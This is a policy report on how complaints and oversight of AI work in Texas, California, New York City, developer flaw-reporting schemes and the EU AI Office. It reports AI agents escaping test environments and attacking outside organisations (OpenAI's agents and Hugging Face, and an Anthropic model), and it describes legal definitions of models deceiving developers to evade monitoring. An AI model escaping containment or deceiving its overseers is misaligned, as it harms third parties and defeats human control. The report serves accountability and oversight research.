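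The word "consumer" may still exclude job applicants. A committee version of the bill, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, defines a consumer as a Texas resident acting in an individual or household context and excludes anyone acting in "a commercial or employment context". The law also bans only intentional discrimination, and a disparate impact is not enough to prove intent. A complaint showing that a tool rejects Black applicants twice as often as white ones would therefore not establish a breach, even if the attorney general accepted it.

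In *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint*, the Texas Attorney General's office tells people to report AI systems on its privacy complaint form. They get a confirmation email with a reference number and may hear nothing more. The office also warns that complaints are open to the public under Texas law. A job seeker may not want future employers to find a complaint about a previous employer.

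The 2025 law requires the attorney general to report to the legislature by November 30 of each even-numbered year on the complaints received, how the office resolved them and any enforcement that followed. The first report was due in 2026.

### California

California's public reporting channel covers disasters and near-disasters. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to let both developers and members of the public report a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, which is one of the largest and most capable AI models. The office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to a portal where either can report confidentially. A report must include the date, a short description, an explanation of why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

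According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the office "shall review" reports from developers but "may review" those from the public. Members of the public have no right to an answer. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which protects the people who make them but makes it hard for outsiders to check whether anyone read them.

The bigger obstacle is the definition of an incident. Three of its four categories require that somebody has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic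 risk. Members of the public would rarely see such deception, and they are unlikely to be the first to report a catastrophe to the state. The channel is probably most useful to contractors, security researchers and others who work close to a developer.

Even a serious failure can fall below SB 53's reporting threshold. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the threshold. A member of the public could have described the incident accurately on the form, and the law still would not have covered it.

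California has not yet published figures on use, because the office's yearly summaries begin on January 1, 2027, and will contain anonymised totals. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how to sort incident information among the choices the state still has to make. That choice will matter a good deal for reports from the public, which are the ones officials don't have to read.

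### New York City's hiring law

The best evidence on open complaints about AI comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. Anyone can complain to the department without showing harm, either through its website or through 311, the city's general telephone line.

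Employers have three main duties, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias, publish a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates in the city that they use the tool and what it assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to provide one. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

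The audit compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". If a tool passes 10 percent of men and 8 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The audit also leaves out age and disability, so it would not have tested for two of the three kinds of discrimination that Derek Mobley alleged against Workday.

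An employer has these duties only if its software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If a recruiter gives the score, a résumé and a cover letter equal weight, the law does not cover the tool. Only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give the score, and the recruiters themselves may not know.

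### The search for published audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested how the law looked to job seekers. They had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits and candidate notices that the law requires employers to make public. The students found audits from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent). Even where the documents existed, job seekers would have had trouble finding and using them.

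The study does not establish whether the 95 percent of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use this kind of software. It might use some but have decided, rightly or wrongly, that recruiters do not rely on it enough for the law to apply. Or it might be breaking the law. The researchers called this result "null compliance" because the three cases look the same from outside.

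The published audits are similarly hard to interpret. Nearly all had impact ratios above 0.8, which could mean that most hiring tools treat these groups fairly evenly. It could also mean that employers with worse results chose not to publish, since a $1,500 fine may worry a company less than giving evidence to a plaintiff's lawyer. An outsider would need the unpublished audits to know which explanation is right.

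Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) found signs of such discretion when they interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. The paper reports that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their software exempt. Sixteen interviews cannot establish how many companies did so, but they suggest that some audits are missing because companies decided the law didn't cover their software, not because they had none.

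The result is discouraging for anyone thinking of complaining, because a researcher with a list of 373 employers that had published no audit would have had no particular reason to accuse any one of them.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that he judged the enforcement "ineffective". His staff had interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and complaint records, and called 311 pretending to have complaints about hiring software.

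Seventy-five percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that 311 often sent callers to other agencies and told one of them to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Most of the calls did not appear in the records as complaints about hiring software, and the department's website did not explain how to make such a complaint. But the sample was only 12 calls, of which three got through, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post by an IT services company. With so few calls, the true share failing to reach the department could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 95 percent.

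The same post reports two real complaints in two years. Timko and Schmidt call the volume "extremely low" and say the department had not looked into why.

The Comptroller's auditors also checked the department's investigations. The department had reviewed 32 companies that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified as publishing bias audits, and it had found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The department had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

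No court or agency has confirmed the 17 potential breaches, and one company may account for several. The department may also have read an ambiguous law more leniently than the auditors did. Still, both teams could read these published documents, and the companies were among the few that had published anything. The comparison did not include employers with no audit on their websites, who are likely to have committed the most serious breaches.

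The department replied that it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The resource constraint is a reasonable explanation, since a city agency has many laws to enforce and must set priorities. The claim about evidence is much weaker, because a department that waits for complaints, and whose hotline loses most of them, would have little evidence of non-compliance whether it was rare or common.

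The department accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, staff training, help from the technology office and more thorough reviews of bias audits. It declined to find out whether complaints could ever be enough, refusing both to study why so few people complained and to create a process for finding breaches without complaints. It also declined to investigate fully the potential violations that the auditors had found, though it might look at some of them.

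WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the department's budget and staff, and that it now has a Research and Analytics Division to support complex investigations. Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

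### Why so few complaints led to so little

Open standing did not cause these failures. Its main risk is too many weak complaints, and there were only two complaints in two years. Requiring complainants to show harm would not have helped either, because few applicants could claim that an auditor's lack of independence had injured them. An open complaint right suits the defects that the Comptroller's staff found, since any expert could spot them in a published document. A university or a campaign group could have complained to the city about each one, if someone had read the audits closely and thought it worth the trouble.

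The hotline explains part of the low volume, but probably not most of it. If 311 lost three-quarters of all complaints, the two that arrived would imply about eight attempts, or about 40 if it lost 95 percent. Even 40 is very few for two years in a city with millions of workers, so most people who might have had a complaint presumably never tried to make one.

Weak investigation would have wasted many complaints even if more people had made them. Suppose 100 people call the hotline with valid complaints, each about a different breach. If a quarter of the calls get through and reviewers recognise one breach in 17, the city will find one or two. Repairing only the hotline would raise this to about six, while repairing only the reviews would raise it to 25. These figures are illustrative, because they assume that all 17 potential problems were real and that the department would handle complaints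 as it handled its review of the 32 companies. But they suggest that a city that can afford only one repair should fix the reviews first.

Neither repair helps applicants who don't know they have anything to report, and not knowing was probably the main reason for the lack of complaints. Applicants learn about the software from a notice, which an employer sends only if it has decided that the law applies. If it wrongly decides that the law doesn't apply, it sends no notice, which both breaks the law and keeps the evidence from the people most likely to complain. Applicants also have little to gain by complaining, since any fine goes to the city and they still don't have the job.

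The AI Act is meant to avoid this problem by making companies declare their exemptions. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, if a vendor decides that a tool for hiring or another sensitive use poses too little risk to count as high-risk, it must write down its reasons and enter the tool in an EU database, most of which is public. An outsider could look up the entry and dispute the reasons, which nobody could do with the 373 New York employers that had published nothing. But private employers don't have to register their use of the tool, so an applicant could not learn from the database whether the company that rejected her had used it.

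## Can outside researchers force a developer or regulator to look?

Outside researchers can often produce better evidence than a single complainant, but they can rarely force anyone to act on it. The one exception is in EU law, which gives researchers a way to compel access to data held by very large online platforms. EU law also gives a panel of appointed experts a formal way to warn the AI Office. Otherwise, researchers depend on a developer's goodwill, publicity, or the complaint channels open to everyone.

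### What repeated testing can show

A researcher who can run hiring software can submit hundreds of applications in pairs that differ in only one detail, such as the applicant's age. If a slight age bias led the software to pass the younger version and reject the older one in 2 percent of pairs, a test of 400 pairs would produce about eight such splits. If the splits were random, the chance that all eight would favour the younger applicant would be 1 in 256.

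Real applicants differ in many ways, so a researcher who can't build matched pairs needs far more data. She would need about 3,200 people in each age group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between pass rates of 10 and 8 percent. Even then, the employer could say that the younger group had better résumés.

Repetition also helps detect rare failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000, someone who has 20 conversations has a 2 percent chance of seeing it. A researcher who runs 3,000 has a 95 percent chance, and if she sees nothing, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A developer can dismiss one screenshot as a fluke more easily than a measured rate that its own engineers can reproduce.

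Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders are also more varied than a developer's staff and have no commercial ties to the company.

### What stops them

Anyone can test a popular chatbot by paying for access. Hiring software is much harder to test because vendors sell it to employers, and a researcher who sends invented applications through an employer's website will probably break the site's terms of use.

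Terms of service can hinder outside research even when access is easy. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, cite clauses against "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", which a company could read broadly enough to forbid most systematic testing. The company can then end a study by suspending the researcher's account, without going to court. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) describes a review that found that none of seven leading generative AI developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws.

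The best-known suspension came in August 2021, when Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy, as its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required. Samuel Levine, who was then at the Commission and now leads enforcement of New York City's hiring law, corrected this claim in a letter, writing that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. The letter could not force Facebook to restore the accounts.

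Researchers in the United States also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The risk of prosecution has fallen. In 2020, in a case brought by academics who wanted to test job sites for discrimination with fake profiles, a federal court held that merely breaking a site's terms is not a crime under the Act. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research, as CyberScoop reports. But that policy concerns security flaws, so a researcher who tests for age bias can't be sure it covers her. A company can also still sue for breach of contract.

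A researcher who avoids all these problems may still get no reply, because no general law in the EU or the United States requires a developer to answer an outsider's report of a flaw. She can take her findings to a regulator, but an EU market surveillance authority has no greater duty to her than to the rejected applicant's neighbour.

### The flaw-report proposal

Software companies faced a similar problem decades ago, and many now publish rules under which outsiders can look for security bugs and report them. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a similar system for general-purpose AI, covering bias and dangerous advice as well as security.

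The process starts with a flaw report, a standard form that Longpre and Appel describe in their summary. The researcher identifies the system, says when she tested it, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. She also says which policy the flaw violates and adds tags that help the developer decide how urgent it is. If the flaw is in the system's outputs, she should include statistics on how often it appears. For the age-bias test, she would send the 400 pairs, her instructions to the model, and the count of splits in each direction.

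The developer publishes rules of engagement that tell researchers what they may test and how. In the legal safe harbor, it promises not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke those rules. This wording favours the researcher because the company has to point to a violation before it can sue. The Justice Department's definition of good faith gives an idea of what such rules contain: the tester must try to avoid harming anyone and must use the results mainly to improve security or safety.

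A promise not to sue does little to help a researcher whose account the company has closed, so some of the same researchers had earlier proposed a technical safe harbor, which also protects against suspension. Safety filters can't easily distinguish a researcher who asks a model for dangerous instructions from a criminal who does the same. A university or another trusted body could therefore vet researchers in advance, or the developer could let researchers appeal mistaken suspensions.

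The last part of the proposal calls for a Disclosure Coordination Center to handle flaws that affect several developers. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, and the person who finds it now has to notify each company separately. The center would receive the report and send it to the developers, the companies that host or build on their models, and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would also set a period for repairs before the details become public.

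If developers adopted all of this, a researcher could test without fear, and her report would reach the people able to fix the flaw. She still couldn't compel an investigation, demand data or appeal if they did nothing. The proposal relies on developers wanting to know about their flaws, which is more plausible for a security hole that embarrasses the company than for a bias that might support a lawsuit against it.

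### What developers have adopted

By late 2026 the largest developers had adopted parts of the proposal, but none appears to have adopted all of it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems, including four run by or for AI developers. They are not neutral, since Longpre also led the original proposal, but anyone can check most of their comparisons against the public forms.

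| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Fields on the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 9–20 |
| Google's AI vulnerability program | Vulnerabilities | No | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | 7 |
| OpenAI's content report form | Safety incidents | No | 12–15 |

Three of the four channels accept only vulnerabilities, which usually means weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A model that rates older applicants lower gives an attacker nothing to exploit, so the age-bias report might not fit any of these three. Longpre and colleagues found that many of the AI researchers they consulted did not know OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

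FLARE-AI, an open-source form with six required fields, is an attempt to build the missing coordination. It can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the organisations that helped develop it, and several members of that wider group have committed to connecting their own systems. It does not yet prepare complaints for regulators such as the AI Office. Security researchers have taken part in trials of its designs, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It could also make it easier to send the low-quality, AI-written bug reports that already burden software maintainers.

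In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programs for other companies, published a standard text for the legal promise to researchers, called the "Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor" (HackerOne, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Adoption is voluntary, and developers that collect reports through HackerOne, as Anthropic does, don't automatically accept the terms.

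In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbor in an open letter. Nearly three years later, researchers have better forms and a model text, but their protection still depends on what each company has chosen to sign.

### A dispute over good faith

People can still argue about whether a researcher followed published rules. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who find security flaws.

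The two companies agreed that the intrusion had happened but disputed Cathedral's conduct and the implications for national security, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Washington Post. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but not its model weights or customers' conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of breaking some of the program's rules, failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating the national security implications. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, a security executive at the AI company Cognition who reviewed the findings at the Post's request, thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside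 suppliers better.

Stamos's view and Anthropic's complaint could both be right, since a researcher can find a serious flaw by unacceptable means. Anthropic closed the access routes regardless of what it thought of Cathedral's conduct, so the disagreement matters more for future researchers. If a safe harbor protects only researchers who followed the rules, and the company they embarrassed is the first to decide whether they did, cautious researchers will stay well inside the rules or not test at all. Companies also have a legitimate worry. Cathedral sells security tools, so it had a commercial reason to make the breach sound dramatic, and a safe harbor with no limits would protect people who take far more data than they need to demonstrate a flaw.

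The case concerned Anthropic's office software rather than the behaviour of its models. Similar arguments could easily arise over model testing, where a researcher may have to produce harmful outputs to show that a safeguard fails. An independent body that decided whether a researcher had acted in good faith would help in both settings, but neither the HackerOne text nor American law creates one.

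### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

In the EU, some researchers can get a regulator to demand data for them under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The article applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated.

A researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for this law. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that she needs the data and can protect it, and publish the results free of charge. The research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to fundamental rights, or assess what the platform does about them. If the coordinator in the country where the platform is established approves her, it sends the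 platform a reasoned request, and the platform must give her access to the data.

The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and it can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator decides. The detailed rules for this procedure took effect on October 29, 2025, so few studies can have completed it.

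A lighter procedure covers data that is already public on a platform, and the Commission has enforced it. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Act overrode a clause in X's terms of service that barred eligible researchers from collecting the data themselves, the kind of clause that stops researchers elsewhere.

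Article 40 would help with some questions about hiring. LinkedIn is a designated platform, so a vetted researcher could ask for data on whether it shows the same job advertisements to older and younger users. She couldn't use the article to get data from a vendor that scores applications for employers, because such a vendor isn't a designated platform. The same limit applies to an AI developer, except for any service the Commission has designated.

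### The scientific panel's alerts

The AI Act gives a scientific panel of independent experts a formal role in the scrutiny of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026. *Article 90* allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions of Article 51, which determines which models are classed as posing systemic risk and therefore carry extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities needed for this classification if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, including after an alert.

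An alert must give reasons, name a point of contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts, and include anything else the panel thinks relevant, such as information it has gathered itself. The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, so it can issue an alert before anyone is harmed.

After informing the board of member-state representatives, the Commission may then use the AI Office's powers to assess the matter, but it doesn't have to, and Article 90 sets no deadline for a decision. An alert from 60 appointed experts would be much harder to ignore than an email from a stranger, but mainly for political reasons.

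Researchers outside the panel cannot require it to consider their findings. They can write to a member, who may or may not take the matter up. A biased hiring tool would rarely qualify anyway, although a bias in a model that hundreds of vendors had built into their products might.

No alert is publicly known as of early December 2026. That is weak evidence of how useful the procedure will be, because the panel is six months old and the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only in August. Article 90 also doesn't require the panel or the Commission to publish alerts, so the panel could have issued one without outsiders knowing.

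### Access by invitation

The outsiders who see the most of a developer's internal evidence are usually those it has invited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

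In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

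The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, with no way of knowing it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks before publication.

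Access has since deepened. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they assess.

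METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), among the first results of this arrangement, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that evidence was removed.

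Reviewers can still disagree with the developer that invited them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR had found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version in response (METR, 2026). No outside complainant has obtained anything comparable.

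But the developer decides whom to invite, and a company with more to hide can invite nobody. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies that don't take part face no equivalent examination unless a regulator requires one.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgment, and when the evidence is secret, other researchers can't check that judgment or learn from it. Invited reviews can still be useful, but her argument is a good reason to want published evidence as well, including from people no developer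 would invite.

### Who chooses what to test?

Researchers' own choices can leave serious failures unexamined. A journal is more likely to publish a surprising flaw in a famous chatbot than another confirmation of a dull one in benefits software. Researchers also tend to test what they can easily reach, which favours products with cheap public access over tools that only employers or government agencies can buy. They may also miss the right question if the people harmed speak another language or use the product in an unexpected way.

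In a user-led audit, many ordinary users decide what counts as a problem, record what a system does to them, and pool their observations. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, ran a large one on YouTube between July 2020 and May 2021. More than 37,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that let them flag any video they regretted watching. They submitted 3,362 reports from 91 countries, and 71 percent were about videos that YouTube's algorithm had recommended. Volunteers were 40 percent more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. The rate of regret was also 60 percent higher in countries where English is not a primary language, a difference that a team testing only in English would have missed.

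The volunteers had chosen to install a tool for reporting bad recommendations, so they weren't typical YouTube users, and each decided for themselves what counted as a regret. The results are therefore a poor estimate of how often YouTube recommends harmful videos to users in general. They are more useful for deciding where to run controlled tests.

Users can also find problems that experts have overlooked. Michelle Lam and colleagues at Stanford (2022) asked 17 people without technical training to audit software that detects toxic comments. Each participant rated a small number of comments, and a program used the ratings to predict where that person would disagree with the software across a much larger set. The participants found several problems that experts had already documented and some that had received little attention, such as the software's tendency to flag slurs that marginalised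 groups have reclaimed.

This answers the objection well for systems whose outputs people can see, but less well for hiring software, because rejected applicants have no scores to pool. In Europe they could each request their own records under data protection law and combine the answers. Drivers for Uber and Ola tried something similar with the help of a campaign group, but they had to sue before an Amsterdam appeal court ordered the companies in April 2023 to disclose more about their automated decisions. Unlike most job applicants, the drivers also knew which company's software was managing them.

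## When do agencies investigate without waiting for a complaint?

An agency usually needs very little evidence to open an own-initiative investigation, one that starts without a complaint. It can also demand documents that no job applicant or researcher could get by asking. But it still has to find out where to look, and the best-known investigations of AI companies so far began after a company, a journalist or a customer made a problem public.

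### What an agency needs to begin

Since 1950, American law has set a low threshold for agencies to demand information. In *United States v. Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court held that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, could do so on suspicion alone, or just to assure itself that nobody was breaking the law. The demand must be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the investigation. To bring a case, the FTC must meet a higher standard and have "reason to believe" that a company broke the law and that a case would serve the public interest.

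In the EU, Regulation 2019/1020 lets market surveillance authorities start investigations on their own initiative, inspect business premises without notice and buy products under a false identity. Once the high-risk rules cover hiring tools, an authority could pose as an employer, buy a tool and send it pairs of near-identical applications, something few researchers could do.

The AI Office can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for documents without first suspecting a breach. It can also evaluate the model itself if the documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access for these evaluations to include the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's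 own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. Anthropic chose to give METR "employee-like access", but the Commission can require such access from providers that would not offer it.

The Commission can use these powers before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, it can also keep a model off the market in the meantime.

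An agency with these powers still has to choose its targets. Suppose 2,000 hiring tools are on sale, 100 of them break the rules, and an authority can examine 20 a year. If it picks at random, it will find about one offender a year. If it picks from tools that people have sent tips about, and a quarter of those break the rules, it will find about five. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so the Office relies partly on providers to disclose their own failures.

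### The AI Office's first test

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. During that year, the Office held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with the developers of the most advanced models. The Commission describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient.

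In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Office's enforcement powers began on August 2. By early September, the Commission had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had not asked every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

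On October 9, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the panel the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether the models ran in environments they could not break out of. Five days later, in Dublin, she said the requests also covered external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

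Virkkunen named no companies in Dublin, but on the same day Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already given the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission sent both companies its requests for information in October, according to Stanciuc.

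Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or found that either company had broken the law.

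If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. It can also fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. The risk of such a fine is probably the main practical difference between the October requests and the earlier voluntary documents.

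The Office did not need a complaint to act, but it was responding to incidents that OpenAI and Hugging Face had themselves disclosed. If neither had disclosed them, the Office might never have known what to ask. Members of the scientific panel were concerned that many other incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews article.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

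The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act does not apply. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not cover testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service.

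A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why a regulator would want to investigate, but it fits the exemption poorly, because the exemption depends on whether a company has released a model, not on how much damage the model did. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. Including "development" would make little sense if nothing that happened before release could count.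 Bloomberg's sources seem to have had a similar argument in mind when they said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The companies could reply that Article 55 binds them only for models they have released, and that one word elsewhere should not remove a general exemption for testing. If a court accepted this, the outcome might depend largely on which model escaped and when its developer released it. The EU's courts would make the final decision, probably years from now.

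A narrow reading would leave the Office unable to act on some of the earliest signs of danger, because developers first see a new model's behaviour in testing. But a broad reading may make developers less willing to disclose an escape, because the disclosure can lead to a fine of hundreds of millions of euros. The duty to report serious incidents is meant to prevent this, but it works only if companies expect the Office to find out anyway.

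### Complaints from companies that build on a model

Article 89 of the *EU AI Act* lets "downstream providers", such as a vendor whose hiring tool sends résumés to a large language model, complain about the model's provider. The complaint must identify the model provider's point of contact, describe the facts, and explain which provisions the model provider allegedly infringed and why.

A vendor of this kind can see faults that its users cannot. Suppose the model's developer releases an update, and the vendor reruns 10,000 stored applications from people over 50. The tool now passes 800 of them, down from 1,000. Nothing else has changed, so the update is the likely cause. Each applicant sees only her own rejection, and the employer may notice only a slightly younger shortlist. The Act also requires the developer to give the vendor technical documentation, which the vendor can use to check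 whether the model behaves as described.

But the vendor would have to show that the developer broke a rule, and supplying a biased model does not necessarily break one. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists three duties for all model providers: documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Only providers of the most advanced models have further duties on systemic risk. The vendor's best argument might be that the documentation did not properly describe the model's limitations.

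The vendor may also prefer to say nothing. Complaining would mean admitting that its own product treats older applicants worse, and would antagonise a supplier it may be unable to replace quickly. The AI Office promises to treat reports confidentially, but under the implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for formal proceedings agrees that the accused company may see them, subject to safeguards for business secrets. A small vendor might reasonably fear that the developer would guess who had complained. A larger vendor that competes with the developer might instead have an incentive to complain too readily.

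In return, the vendor gets one right that an ordinary complainant lacks. If its complaint led to formal proceedings, the Commission must let the vendor give its views before closing them without a decision against the developer. The vendor still cannot make the Commission open proceedings or stop it from closing them.

### The FTC's chatbot inquiry

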